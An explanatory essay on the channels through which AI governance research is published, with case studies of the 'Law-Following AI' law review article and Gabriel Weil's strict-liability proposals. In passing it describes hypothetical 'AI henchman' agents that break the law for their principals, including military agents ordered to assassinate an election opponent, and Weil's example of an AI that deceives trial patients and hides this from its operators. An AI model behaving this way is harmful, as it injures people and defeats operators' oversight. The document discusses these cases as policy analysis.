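# Publishing channels for AI governance and policy research

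## What counts as publishing AI governance research

AI governance research is work on the laws, institutions, standards and company rules that should guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. Lawyers, economists, political scientists, computer scientists and AI company staff write it. They publish in largely unconnected places, including law reviews, computer science conferences, think tank websites and the open paper server arXiv. Much of this work never becomes public.

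AI governance is loosely defined. Maas (2023), in *Advanced AI governance*, defines it as the study and shaping of the "norms, policies, laws, processes, and institutions" that affect how AI is developed and used, with more powerful future systems in mind. A rougher definition comes from the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people who worry about AI risk post their work. In an exchange on the page *All of MarkusAnderljung's Comments + Replies*, a user guessed that AI governance meant all the non-technical things people need to sort out about AI risk. Markus Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, called this basically a favourite definition, but acknowledged that negative definitions are not very satisfying. Because a field this broad has no discipline of its own, it has no obvious journal.

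### Why there is no common journal

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act*, give a rough measure of how scattered this research is across journals. In October 2024 they searched the Web of Science, an index of academic literature, for papers on governing the kinds of AI system that the European Union's AI Act bans or treats as high-risk, and had 510 after screening. *Sustainability* had published the most, with 14, followed by *Computer Law & Security Review* with 12 and two journals with 7 each. The top fourteen journals account for 87 papers, about one in six.

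That count probably overstates how scattered AI policy research itself is. Education was by far the largest category, with 186 records, and a paper on ChatGPT in the classroom naturally goes to an education journal. The search also missed any work that wasn't in an academic index.

Some journals are devoted to the subject. A guide from the European Commission's library lists *AI & Society*, which dates from 1987, and the newer *AI and Ethics*. Cambridge University Press publishes *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance*, whose themed issues bring together law, business, applied ethics and computer science. But specialist journals compete with the venues each author's discipline already uses. A law professor's colleagues read law reviews and a computer scientist's read conference papers, while a company employee may need no academic publication at all.

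A doctoral student who felt this lack asked on the Effective Altruism Forum where to send work on AI governance, other than *Futures*, a journal of foresight studies the student had heard good things about. Anderljung advised choosing journals that are prestigious in one's own field, such as *International Organization* or *International Security* in political science, but added that even this might not be worth the effort. Anderljung thought less prestigious journals, such as *Global Policy*, would be more open to the topic. A second researcher agreed, listed other titles, from *Contemporary Security Policy* to the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, and mentioned having published in the *Melbourne Journal of International Law* through a special issue on technology. The two replies have no journals in common. Together they name seventeen, none of which is among the fourteen busiest in the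 count by Kim and colleagues.

### Some terms

In peer review, other specialists assess a manuscript before an editor decides whether to publish it. The scholarly articles in *AI & Society* go through this process. The journal also publishes position papers, debates and book reviews, so readers cannot tell what kind of text they are reading just because it appears in a peer-reviewed journal.

A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before peer review, often on arXiv. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that rules should target the uses and effects of AI and not its technical specification. It was posted on arXiv in June 2025, so anyone drafting a rule could read it nine months before it appeared at the Symposium on Computer Science and Law in March 2026.

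A preprint is usually called a working paper when an institution issues it in a numbered series or an author posts it on a repository such as SSRN. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), for example, is the second paper of 2026 in the series of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), an independent legal research organisation. It starts from the large number of state AI bills in the United States (over 1,200 in 2025, almost 150 of them enacted) and sorts AI laws by the harm they address, the design of the rule and the company or person it applies to. The paper is dated March 2026 and cites a magazine article from 6 March. It is called a primer in the abstract and an "Article" in the acknowledgements, and people often use these labels this loosely.

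Grey literature is the broader category of reports, briefs and papers that organisations issue outside journals and academic presses. *Towards a Prague Definition of Grey Literature* proposes a more exact definition, covering documents from government, academia, business and industry that are good enough for a library or repository to collect but "not controlled by commercial publishers", meaning that publishing is not the producing body's main activity. The literature review by Maas fits this definition, as do most working papers. The review is more than 110 pages long, has a number in a LawAI series and tells readers how to cite it, but no journal or press was involved in publishing it.

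A policy brief is a short document that sets out a problem and recommends action to officials. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) is effectively one, although LawAI files it as commentary. It opens by saying that a bill has two legal defects and that both need fixing. By contrast, Curl and Rozenshtein's paper is fifty pages long, and they say outright that they advocate no specific policy.

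### Four questions to put to a channel

A document's label is little help in judging how far to trust it or whether it could have mattered. It is more useful to ask who decides to publish it, what anyone checks beforehand, how long it takes to go from draft to publication, and who reads it.

The decision to publish may rest with law students, a research director, a company's lawyers, the author alone, or an editor who has referees' reports. Who decides matters because each can refuse for different reasons. An editor may find a sound paper too narrow for the journal, while a company may find it awkward.

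How papers are checked varies even more. Maas thanks thirty people for comments, many of them specialists in AI policy, and Curl and Rozenshtein thank twelve named readers and LawAI's editors. Such comments can be better informed than two anonymous referee reports. But the author usually picks the readers and can ignore them, and outsiders can see who commented but not what they objected to.

Time is the easiest of the four to establish, if measured from a finished draft. An author can post a preprint as soon as the draft is done. At the slower end, Cambridge Core's *propose a themed issue*, a page for people who want to edit a journal issue, allows six to seven months for the full issue to appear.

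Readership is the hardest to measure. Download counts don't show whether a reader is a Senate aide or a student, and an official who uses a paper may never cite it.

### A vote in three months, a journal in a year

No channel does well on all four counts, because the goals conflict. Suppose a lawyer finds a serious flaw in an AI bill three months before the legislature votes on it. A journal that takes a year will publish the analysis nine months after the vote. The referees may have improved it a great deal, but by then the bill may have passed with the flaw in it. A memo can reach legislative staff within a week, but they will have to take its reasoning largely on trust.

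A similar case in 2025 moved faster. In May, the US House of Representatives passed a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any AI regulation. It was part of a budget bill, and the Senate's Byrd Rule restricts what such bills may contain. Arnold and Bullock drafted their memo on 26 June without intending to publish it, but they published it within four days, with a note that the problems it described still applied to the bill's text as of 2:50 pm on 30 June. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July.

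LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that its staff briefed congressional aides in those weeks and that its memos circulated widely and reached the press. The report is LawAI's account of its own work, and it also invites donations. It shows that the analysis reached congressional aides in time to be useful, sooner than any journal could have published it, but not that it changed any votes.

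Fast work sometimes has to rely on guesses, though. Later that year, supporters of a moratorium tried again through a different bill that Congress had to pass. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* came out before the text of the new provision was public, so its analysis relied on a guess that the provision would resemble the old one. Slower work can miss a vote and still be useful if the same dispute keeps returning. The question of whether federal law should override state AI laws came back within months, and a careful article begun in June 2025 would have found plenty of readers in 2026.

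*Reproducibility* (2025) argues that research findings need to be checked. It reports that the number of AI publications grew about 50 per cent faster than in most other domains between 2019 and 2024. It warns that without agreed research standards, policymakers will struggle to tell good findings from noise, and companies that know more than their regulators could exploit the confusion. This concern is strongest for empirical claims, because a legislative aide can't rerun an experiment on an AI model, while another lawyer can check a four-day-old reading of the Byrd Rule in an afternoon.

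The student in the forum thread had weighed the same trade-off. They thought that journals attract new researchers to the field, supply outside criticism and lend legitimacy, while posting online is faster and lets others build on the work sooner. They leaned towards posting online in general, but towards journals for work already in academic form, such as chapters of a doctorate. Another reply pointed to the Unjournal, which evaluates papers without publishing them, so an author can get expert criticism and still submit to a journal afterwards.

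A privately circulated memo may be the most useful thing its author ever writes, even if only three committee staffers see it, but nobody else can correct it and it doesn't become part of the public record. Maas estimates that the review captures at best about 70 per cent of the work on many of its questions, partly because a significant share of the important work is unpublished.

### One institute, many channels

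Authors and organisations spread their work over several channels. LawAI is a useful example because it reports its work in detail. It had 28 staff at the end of 2025 and spent $5.1 million that year. It counts more than 30 publications for 2025, including an article in the *Fordham Law Review*, a book from Oxford University Press and pieces in *Lawfare*, an online magazine on law and national security. It also drafted model legislation, reviewed proposed policy for legislatures and explained legal points to reporters, and most of that work does not appear in bibliographies.

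Most of the institute's recent publications are short pieces that can be produced quickly. The twenty most recent entries on its publication list, LawAI's *Research*, date from August to November 2026 and include twelve commentaries, six research articles and two reports. Seven of the commentaries appeared in October. These counts don't measure effort, since one research article can take longer than all seven commentaries.

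The pieces also have quite different readers. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that the United States should offer China access to chips in exchange for a mutual slowdown in AI development, and is written for people who follow foreign policy. A month earlier, the institute published an explainer for engineers at AI companies on how to press their employers to report risks fully under a California law. There is probably no journal that all those engineers read. The proceedings of a 2025 workshop with more than forty participants are for legal scholars. Their abstract is on the same page as LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, a short proposal to require congressional approval for each of the government's riskiest uses of AI.

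Publications also differ in how long they take to produce. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI security institute, and LawAI published a report in August. In April 2026, LawAI announced a scholarly commentary on the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, a joint project with the University of Cambridge. The commentary took longer, with a dozen outside contributors and a team of editors working on it through the second half of 2025 before the first chapters appeared.

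Individual authors do the same. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and a visiting fellow at the institute, released a paper on open AI models with two co-authors in August 2025, for publication in the *Wisconsin Law Review* in 2026. In November he gave a lecture in Toledo on how AI could concentrate presidential power, and *Lawfare* then published the text. His working paper with Curl followed in March. He had used four channels in eight months, each with a different gatekeeper. LawAI lists journal-bound papers like the one on open models as research articles, so readers can't tell from the label whether a journal has accepted the text or anyone outside the institute has checked it.

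## Student-edited law reviews and the article "Law-Following AI"

American law schools mostly leave their journals to students, so students, rather than editors who work in the field, usually choose the articles. They also check the footnotes, and a new student board takes over each year. *Law-Following AI: Designing AI Agents to Obey Human Laws*, a LawAI publication by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), appeared in the student-edited *Fordham Law Review*.

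### From submission to offer

Most law reviews take submissions through a commercial website, Scholastica. It hosts 747 of them, of which 195 are general and most of the rest are specialized, according to its *Law Review Submission Insights* (2026). Authors can send the same manuscript to dozens of journals at once, which peer-reviewed journals generally forbid. The two submission seasons start around 1 February and 1 August. In 2025, about a third of submissions arrived in the six weeks after 1 February and about a fifth in the six weeks after 1 August.

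Editors then receive more text than any committee could read. In an April 2025 letter, the *George Washington Law Review* reported over 2,500 submissions for 8 places. The law professor Frank Fagan cites the letter in *The Coming Law Review Shortage* (2025). At Scholastica's median length of about 21,700 words, those submissions would total about 54 million words. Fagan describes students skimming abstracts and introductions, and treating the author's prestige and the topic's trendiness as signs of quality.

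Some journals try to prevent this. Stanford Law Review promises in *Article Submissions* that, until after the final vote, only the senior articles editor, who deals with authors, will know who wrote a piece. Review has several stages, and the whole articles committee reads every piece it accepts. Stanford also uses peer review, "albeit in a form amenable to the typical law review selection timeframes", which presumably means a quick opinion from a specialist. But many authors post drafts online, so anonymity depends on editors not searching for the title.

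Authors often use a first offer to get faster decisions from journals they prefer. If a mid-ranked journal gives an author four days to accept an offer, the author can send an expedite request to every journal they would prefer, naming the journal that made the offer and the deadline. This gives editors who haven't opened the manuscript a reason to read it before others. If one of them makes an offer, the author can use it to request faster decisions from higher-ranked journals. Florida State's law review generally gives authors two to four days to answer an ordinary offer, according to FSU Law Review's *Publication Offers*. When it receives an expedite request, it prefers to have seven to ten days to respond, according to its *Expedited Review Requests*.

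Stanford and several other journals promised in 2011 to give every author at least seven days to decide on an offer, which leaves time to try elsewhere. Under its rules for February 2026, NYU Law Review gave authors only one hour to accept an offer made after an expedite request. No other committee can read 20,000 words and vote in an hour, so the author had to accept NYU's offer or keep the one they already had. In its more recent *Article Submissions Guidelines*, the journal doesn't mention the one-hour limit but warns that a request with a deadline less than a week away may put the submission at a disadvantage.

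In 2025, acceptances took 19 days on average and rejections took 47. Scholastica thinks many boards hold submissions until they have filled their volume, then reject the rest at once. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy complained that multiple submissions and fast-moving requests for expedited review overwhelm student editors, and proposed that authors commit to accepting the first offer they get. Authors would then have to think harder about where to submit, but an unknown author would lose the chance to use one offer to seek a better one.

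### What the article argues

"Law-Following AI", by O'Keefe and colleagues, asks what a loyal AI agent should do when breaking the law would serve its principal, the person who instructs it and for whom it acts. The article defines AI agents as systems that can do anything a person can do at a computer, with the skill of a human expert. It calls an agent that will break the law whenever that would serve its principal an "AI henchman". Such an agent may obey most laws most of the time, but only to avoid trouble, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. A law-following AI refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out lawful ones.

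"Law-Following AI" argues that agents should be required to follow the law because the usual remedy, making an agent's principal pay for the harm it does, is weak. Legal immunities often protect governments and their officials, and an AI henchman in a government job may be more willing than a human official to follow an unlawful order. The article concludes that the law should place duties on the agents themselves. Agents would be "legal actors", with duties but not necessarily any rights, rather than legal persons like companies. The law should also require developers to build agents that keep to these duties whatever their principals want. In high-stakes settings, above all in government, anyone deploying an agent would first have to show that it follows the law. Elsewhere, fines and liability might be enough.

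Older proposals of this kind assumed that programmers would have to translate particular laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this assumption is out of date because language models can already read and reason about statutes with some reliability. "Law-Following AI" gives priority to criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law rather than requiring obedience to every law, and an agent might sometimes be allowed to take a legal risk.

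The hardest legal objection is that many acts are crimes only if the person intended them, and it is controversial whether an AI system can intend anything. "Law-Following AI" argues that the law could handle this in several ways, but it doesn't choose one and lists the question among those that need more research.

"Law-Following AI" is 73 pages long. About seven of them cover the objection about intent, and a research agenda fills most of the last six. Two stories show what AI henchmen might do. In one, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate the opponent. The footnotes cite the murder statute and the Pentagon's manual on the law of war, and discuss whether the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on presidential immunity would protect the president. A policy brief would have room for the story but not the footnotes, which a lawyer needs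 to judge whether the gap in the law is real.

"Law-Following AI" is 73 pages, which is long even for a law review article. Yale's rule of thumb is that 25,000 words make about 50 journal pages, so the article has roughly 36,000 words. That exceeds Stanford's limit of 30,000 words and the 35,000-word limit on the University of Pennsylvania Law Review's *Submissions* page.

### From forum post to print

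The idea first appeared in 2022, in O'Keefe's posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. One commenter on *Law-Following AI 1* objected that an AI system that followed human preferences would obey any good law anyway, so building in the law would add little. O'Keefe answered that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously followed the law than among agents that ignored it.

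O'Keefe and colleagues posted a draft of the article, dated 2 May 2025, on the repository SSRN. On 13 May, O'Keefe announced it in a newsletter post, Jural Networks' *Law-Following AI*, as a working paper forthcoming in the *Fordham Law Review* that autumn, so the student editors had accepted it by then. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), a short version for policy readers, came out in *Lawfare* on 14 May. The *Fordham Law Review* printed the article around September, in the first issue of volume 94.

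Readers could therefore see the argument about four months before it was printed. The editing in between seems to have been light, at least in the abstract. The pre-publication version of *Law-Following AI* said that designing public policy for AI agents "will be" one of society's most important tasks, and "will be" became "is" in print.

The article received its most concentrated expert criticism too late to change much. LawAI held a workshop on the article at the University of Cambridge on 6–8 August 2025, and the article's footnotes cite web pages visited as late as 1 August. Participants came from law, computer science and related fields. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that some thought ordinary liability could restrain private companies. Others doubted it because insurers would often pay the damages, and insurance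 against cyberattacks does not seem to have made companies more secure. Few disputed that liability is weaker against AI agents in government, where the article's case is strongest.

Participants also found problems the proposal would create. People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as speed limits. Someone would have to decide whether an agent should read a statute by its wording or its purpose. An agent might learn that men commit more violent crime and then refuse a request from a man that it would grant to a woman.

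The proceedings appeared in *Lawfare* on 8 May 2026, nine months after the workshop. They still use "this spring" to mean the spring of 2025, when an OpenAI model earned top marks in law exams. Hernandez Delgado (2025) published a separate critique much sooner, in the September preprint *The Law-Following AI Framework*, and found the proposal sound in law but doubted that it was technically feasible. Most of the visible response to the article so far has come from other scholars.

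### What cite-checking catches

After acceptance, student editors look up each cited source and confirm that it exists, that quotations are accurate and that the cited passage supports the sentence. Yale Law Journal's *Volume 136 Submission Guidelines* require a page reference for almost every citation, which shows the editor where to look. Two student editors quoted in ABA Journal's *AI takes on starring role in 4 articles published by law journal* thought that AI-written prose needs the full check, in which the editor finds the exact language in the source that supports each claim.

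Most web sources in "Law-Following AI" have a permanent archive link, and many others have a note saying that the *Fordham Law Review* has a copy on file. A reader in ten years will be able to see these sources as they were when cited, which most think-tank reports can't offer. Small errors still get through, such as note 20's misspelling of a researcher's name that note 13 spells correctly.

A cite-check does not test whether the source is right, whether the authors missed contrary work or whether the conclusion follows. To show how fast AI is improving at coding, "Law-Following AI" cites two scores on a test of real programming problems, 1.9 per cent for the best model in the test's original paper and 64.6 per cent by March 2025. A student can confirm both numbers in minutes. But the authors disclose in a footnote that the second score comes from a version of the test that people had checked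 for quality, so the two are not strictly comparable. A computer scientist refereeing the article might have asked for a like-for-like figure, though the trend would almost certainly have held.

Outsiders did read the article for substance. O'Keefe and colleagues thank nineteen people by name, including several AI researchers, and also thank discussants at a Georgetown research centre. As with LawAI's own reports, the authors chose these readers.

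For statistical work, the journals at Stanford, Yale and NYU also expect authors to provide their data, and Yale's reserves the right to refuse a paper if it cannot reproduce the results.

### Fagan's forecast of a shortage

Fagan estimates that American law reviews have room for about 5,600 articles a year and that authors write about 5,000, counting each article once even if it goes to several journals. Language models could raise the supply to about 8,000.

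Fagan starts with 5,000 law professors and supposes that a quarter of them write two articles a year, half write one every two years and the rest write none, for a total of 3,750 articles a year. Practitioners, foreign scholars, aspiring professors and academics outside law add another 1,200. In the scenario with AI, the most productive professors write three articles a year each and those in the middle group write one each, for a total of 6,250. The other authors write 1,850.

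Fagan calls these figures rough, and asked Scholastica for better data, which it declined to share. The estimate of capacity is probably too low, because Fagan's table includes 350 specialty journals, while Scholastica's public count is 542. If the missing 192 each publish six articles a year, the lowest rate in the table, there are about 6,800 places. Fagan also puts the coming shortfall at about 3,000 articles a year, but that is the growth in the supply of articles. With 8,000 articles and 5,600 places, 2,400 would go unpublished, and with 6,800 places, 1,200 would. Some of the extra journals may publish very little, so the shortfall is probably between 1,200 and 2,400 articles a year.

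Fagan could instead be underestimating output by supposing that AI cuts drafting from months to days or weeks. In June 2026, TaxProf Blog's *Perlman* (2026) reported that Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University's law school, had used Claude Fable 5 to generate a law review article in under an hour. At that speed, submissions are limited mainly by how many articles people are willing to put their names to, which Fagan has no way to estimate. The first signs of an increase in submissions were modest. Acceptances on Scholastica fell from one in 12 decisions in 2024 to one in 14 in 2025, which the company thinks could mean slightly more submissions or somewhat choosier editors.

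### AI-written text in the top law reviews

Julian Nyarko, an empirical legal scholar, measured how much AI-written text top law reviews publish by running their articles through the detector Pangram. The philosophy blog Leiter Reports quotes the results in *How often is AI being used to write (some or all of) law review articles*.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles examined | 273 | 165 |
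| Articles with any AI signal | 9 (3.3%) | 25 (15.2%) |
| Articles with more than 5% AI-written words | 5 (1.8%) | 9 (5.5%) |
| AI-written share of all words | 0.20% | 1.10% |

One 2026 article scored 64.6 per cent. Nyarko expected to find AI use in the footnotes, which are tedious to write, but found most signs of it in the main text and abstracts.

The rise in AI text is probably real, but the amount is uncertain. Pangram's *Do Law Schools Use AI Detectors?* gives the company's own figure for its false positive rate, 1 in 10,000. Opinio Juris' *My Adventure in AI-Assisted “Writing” and Detection* (2026) rates Pangram the best detector and says most detectors significantly underestimate AI text but rarely flag human writing. A law professor who writes anonymously for Above the Law quotes research on published abstracts in which Pangram flagged 64 to 80 per cent of texts that AI had only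 lightly edited, and missed more than 96 per cent of AI rewrites that had been further processed to sound human. Nyarko's 25 articles may therefore include some that a person wrote and a chatbot tidied, and leave out well-disguised AI text. A detector also can't show whether the author got the thesis from a chatbot. And since articles take months to reach print, many of those published in 2026 probably date from 2025, when the models were weaker.

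Brian Leiter, who runs the blog, thought whoever wrote the 64.6 per cent article should lose their job, which is a heavy penalty to base on a detector score.

### What the journals now require

In a November 2024 survey described in the ABA Journal, 68 per cent of the law journals that replied had no AI policy, and many did not reply. By 2026 several leading journals had AI policies.

Stanford Law Review's *AI Policy* (2026) permits AI use but requires authors to disclose it when it significantly affected the work, such as by generating arguments or drafting large sections. The disclosure appears in a footnote. Authors need not disclose minor copy-editing or help in finding sources. NYU Law Review's *Author Use of AI Policy* (2026) is much stricter. It covers deliberate use of AI for research as well as writing, and authors who are unsure whether to disclose must do so. An invented source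 found before acceptance disqualifies the submission, although the author may respond first. Yale also requires a statement on AI use and may reject any piece with sources it cannot verify. Under California Law Review's *AI Author Policy* (2026), accepted authors must sign an agreement that has been in force since 28 January 2026.

These rules rely heavily on authors' honesty, backed up by the cite-check. Students who look up every source will find the invented ones, but they are much less likely to notice an undisclosed AI-written argument with genuine footnotes. Some journals may use AI detectors to catch these, and the University of Toronto Faculty of Law Review's *Generative AI Use Policy* allows the journal to use them on suspicious papers. The professor at *Above the Law* objects to journals doing so secretly, because an author who receives a rejection without explanation cannot contest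 a false positive.

### The case for and against student editors

Student editors work quickly. An average of 19 days to acceptance is remarkably short for an academic journal, and "Law-Following AI" went from posted draft to print in about four months. Student editors also accept long articles and new subjects. O'Keefe and colleagues were writing about agents that, by their own definition, did not yet exist, and they wanted to change who can owe a legal duty. Specialist referees might reasonably have asked them to settle the question of intent before proposing anything, but that might have delayed the article by a year.

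The main complaint about student editors is that they judge articles by their authors. Fagan expects this to get worse as submissions grow, because editors short of time will rely on whatever they can see at a glance. Anonymous review helps, but an expedite request has to name the journal that made the first offer, so even editors who don't know who the author is learn that another board wanted the article. If a famous name influenced that board, it also gives the article an advantage at the next journal.

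For research on AI, student editors' lack of technical expertise may matter more. Second- and third-year law students can often tell whether a reading of a statute is plausible, but few can judge whether developers know how to build an agent that reliably refuses illegal orders. Hernandez Delgado questioned "Law-Following AI" on this point. Journals could send such questions to outside experts, and some have set up faculty boards to answer them. Fagan reports that student editors seldom consult these boards, which tend to fall out of use as one year's students replace the last.

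## Policy magazines and expert blogs in the debate on strict liability for AI

Policy magazines and expert blogs publish short articles on current questions of law and policy. Editors choose the articles, which use links instead of footnotes. Academics often use these outlets to bring the ideas in a long paper to people who would never read it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, did so repeatedly with *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper of about 80 pages dated 13 January 2024. Weil argues that AI companies should pay for the harm their systems cause even when the companies have been careful, and should sometimes pay extra because a catastrophe nearly happened.

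### Strict liability and punitive damages

Tort law lets injured people sue whoever harmed them, but they usually have to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Weil expects this to be very hard with advanced AI, because the victim must point to a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and courts don't count "not building the system" as one. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts already apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite, and Weil wants them to apply it to training and deploying unpredictable AI systems.

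Strict liability doesn't help when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for, because further damage costs a bankrupt company nothing. Weil proposes that courts charge for this risk earlier, by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation when a system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe.

Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) describes an AI system that recruits patients for a drug trial, deceives some of them into taking part and hides this from its operators. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. Under negligence they may get nothing if the developer followed standard practice, while under strict liability they would get $10 million in total. If the jury also found that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected harm would be $2 billion, and each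 participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

Current law would make such an award difficult to obtain. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they dislike punitive awards that are many times the compensation. This one would be 200 times the compensation. There is also no precedent for basing the sum on harm that never happened. Weil thinks courts have the power to change these rules but legislatures are more likely to do so.

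### From the paper to a California bill

On 13 February 2024, Weil posted a summary of the paper, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. The summary includes the paper's proposals on strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance, but omits those on which harms count as foreseeable, on damages for loss of life, and on paying part of any punitive award into an AI safety fund. Weil adds that he is highly confident in the account of existing law but that the proposals are much more controversial.

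One reader worried that liability would discourage only small accidents. Weil agreed that the scheme would work badly if companies expected few "warning shots", meaning smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger, and acknowledged that companies might learn to prevent these without making a catastrophe much less likely. To prevent this, punitive damages would have to depend heavily on whether the measures that prevent the small harm also reduce the large risk. Six days later, a follow-up post asked technical researchers to help put the damages formula into practice.

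By 17 April the argument was being discussed on a podcast, AXRP. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), host Daniel Filan first asked what tort law is, since most listeners would not be lawyers.

In May, Weil applied the argument in *Lawfare* to a pending bill. *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024) supports the bill, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety precautions, but objects that it made them liable only if they failed to take the precautions it listed. Weil wanted strict liability instead, along with compulsory insurance that increased with a model's dangerous capabilities. The bill already allowed punitive damages, but Weil wanted their size to depend on the uninsurable risk. The bill also capped civil penalties at 10 per cent of most training costs for a first violation and 30 per cent for later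 ones, whereas Weil would have tied them to the risk because expensive models aren't necessarily dangerous.

These requests were specific enough for a legislative aide to turn into amendments. To make room for them, Weil dropped the paper's discussion of what liability cannot do. The legislature passed SB 1047 without strict liability, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California enacted a different law, SB 53, the following year.

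### The exchange in *Lawfare*

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, published in *Lawfare* on 24 May 2024, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) take a different view, arguing that tort law has an important but "subsidiary" role. Matthew van der Merwe was, like Anderljung, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, later co-wrote "Law-Following AI". They think tort law can fill the gap until the United States regulates frontier AI and can support regulation afterwards. Courts can adapt to new technology case by case, and companies would find many courts harder to lobby than a single agency. But the three would probably choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one.

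They give several reasons. Someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that AI was involved. Courts sometimes limit enormous liabilities, and no company can pay more than it has. Election interference is hard to sue over. Cases can take years or even decades, and most settle without producing new law. Liability also depends on companies judging their own risks sensibly, so the company that most underestimates its model's dangers may be the most eager to release it. Strict liability could also discourage useful AI, because a developer would pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit. They leave open whether strict liability is desirable and call for more research.

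Weil replied in August, agreeing that existing law falls short on very large harms and proposing punitive damages for near misses. To address the problem of slow courts, Weil wants legislatures to set the rules in advance, so that companies change their behaviour before anyone sues. Weil would counter companies' overconfidence with compulsory insurance, because a more cautious insurer would then have to agree before a dangerous system could be deployed. If AI brings wide public benefits, Weil would rather subsidise them directly than excuse developers from paying for the harm.

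The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Both want legislation, see a use for insurance, and accept that tort law can't deal with election interference. They still disagree about who should decide how much safety is enough. Van der Merwe and colleagues want regulators to set minimum precautions before anything goes wrong. Weil thinks companies know their own systems far better than regulators do and will look for new precautions if they expect to pay for harm that the known ones don't prevent.

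Critics say that a jury can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil's best point is that regulators also need such an estimate, at least implicitly, and have to make it earlier, before anyone has seen how the system fails. This is a good answer, but it overlooks that a regulator can require a sensible test without putting an exact figure on the risk, whereas punitive damages are directly proportional to that figure. If the jury in the drug trial case settled on 0.02 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million.

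Insurance is a weaker answer. Van der Merwe and colleagues had already warned that insurers might be unable to cover catastrophic AI risks. In that case, a developer without enough capital to insure itself could not deploy, and the insurance requirement would work much like a licence. Weil admits that the idea is "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation.

The reply also misreads its opponents in two places. They mention the Price-Anderson Act, which caps the liability of nuclear power companies, only to show that legislatures can change liability rules, but Weil says they suggest it might be a good model for AI. They also say that strict liability gives "especially clear" incentives to do more than regulation requires and that negligence can give such incentives too, but Weil says they acknowledge that only strict liability rewards companies for seeking out new safety measures.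 A referee who shared the opponents' view would probably have caught both errors.

On balance, the exchange improved the argument. Weil had to explain how the proposal would work with slow courts and reckless companies, and readers had both the case for strict liability and expert objections to it within about three months. But the format was less good at settling the question. Van der Merwe and colleagues left strict liability as a topic for research, and the fuller treatment came two years later in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis for AI liability, but warns that tort liability has some perverse effects and calls regulation in advance "urgently required".

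### The *Noema* essay

Weil wrote again for *Noema*, a general-interest magazine, around September 2024, when SB 1047 had passed and was awaiting the governor's decision. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares AI developers to people who keep pet tigers, and uses an SUV accident to explain negligence. If a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a heavy car. Weil expects courts to judge AI just as narrowly, asking whether the developer used standard safety methods but not whether it should have released the system at all.

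The main addition is a challenge to Anthropic, which had told California lawmakers in a letter that it preferred holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes to enforcing rules before any harm occurred. Weil points out that nobody can sue after human extinction, and that a company whose system killed a million people would be bankrupt. Weil therefore argues that a company that takes these risks seriously and dislikes prescriptive rules should accept punitive damages for near misses.

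Weil also calculates how the rarity of warning shots limits the harm that punitive damages can cover. With 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a harm 1,000 times larger than the maximum insurable loss, but with 10 the multiple falls to ten. For a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the awards would have to average $1 billion in the first case and $100 billion in the second.

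The drug trial example therefore has a gap. An award of $2 billion covers the full risk only if there are about 500 such lawsuits for every catastrophe. If the odds of catastrophe are 0.2 per cent, every deployment of this kind would have to lead to a lawsuit. If only one in ten did, the award would have to be $20 billion. The *Lawfare* reply concedes that liability works poorly when warning shots are unlikely, but it doesn't adjust the figure.

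Near the end, Weil accepts that liability won't restrain governments and suggests the remedy that O'Keefe and colleagues later worked out, law-following AI.

### How the magazines choose and check articles

Three outlets publish fairly detailed rules. Lawfare has its *Editorial Guidelines*. Tech Policy Press, a non-profit site on technology and democracy, has contributor guidelines. War on the Rocks, which covers defence and foreign policy, has its *Editorial Guidelines for Pitching and Submitting*.

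| | Lawfare | Tech Policy Press | War on the Rocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Not stated | Finished draft | Pitch, then draft |
| Length in words | 1,500–3,000, flexible | 800–1,500 | 800–2,500 |
| Turnaround | Not stated | Prompt acknowledgement; topical pieces first | One day to over a week for review and editing, after an accepted pitch |
| Checks | Articles must be factually rigorous, with many links | Editors check accuracy and ask about conflicts of interest | Editors use links to check facts; experts often review |
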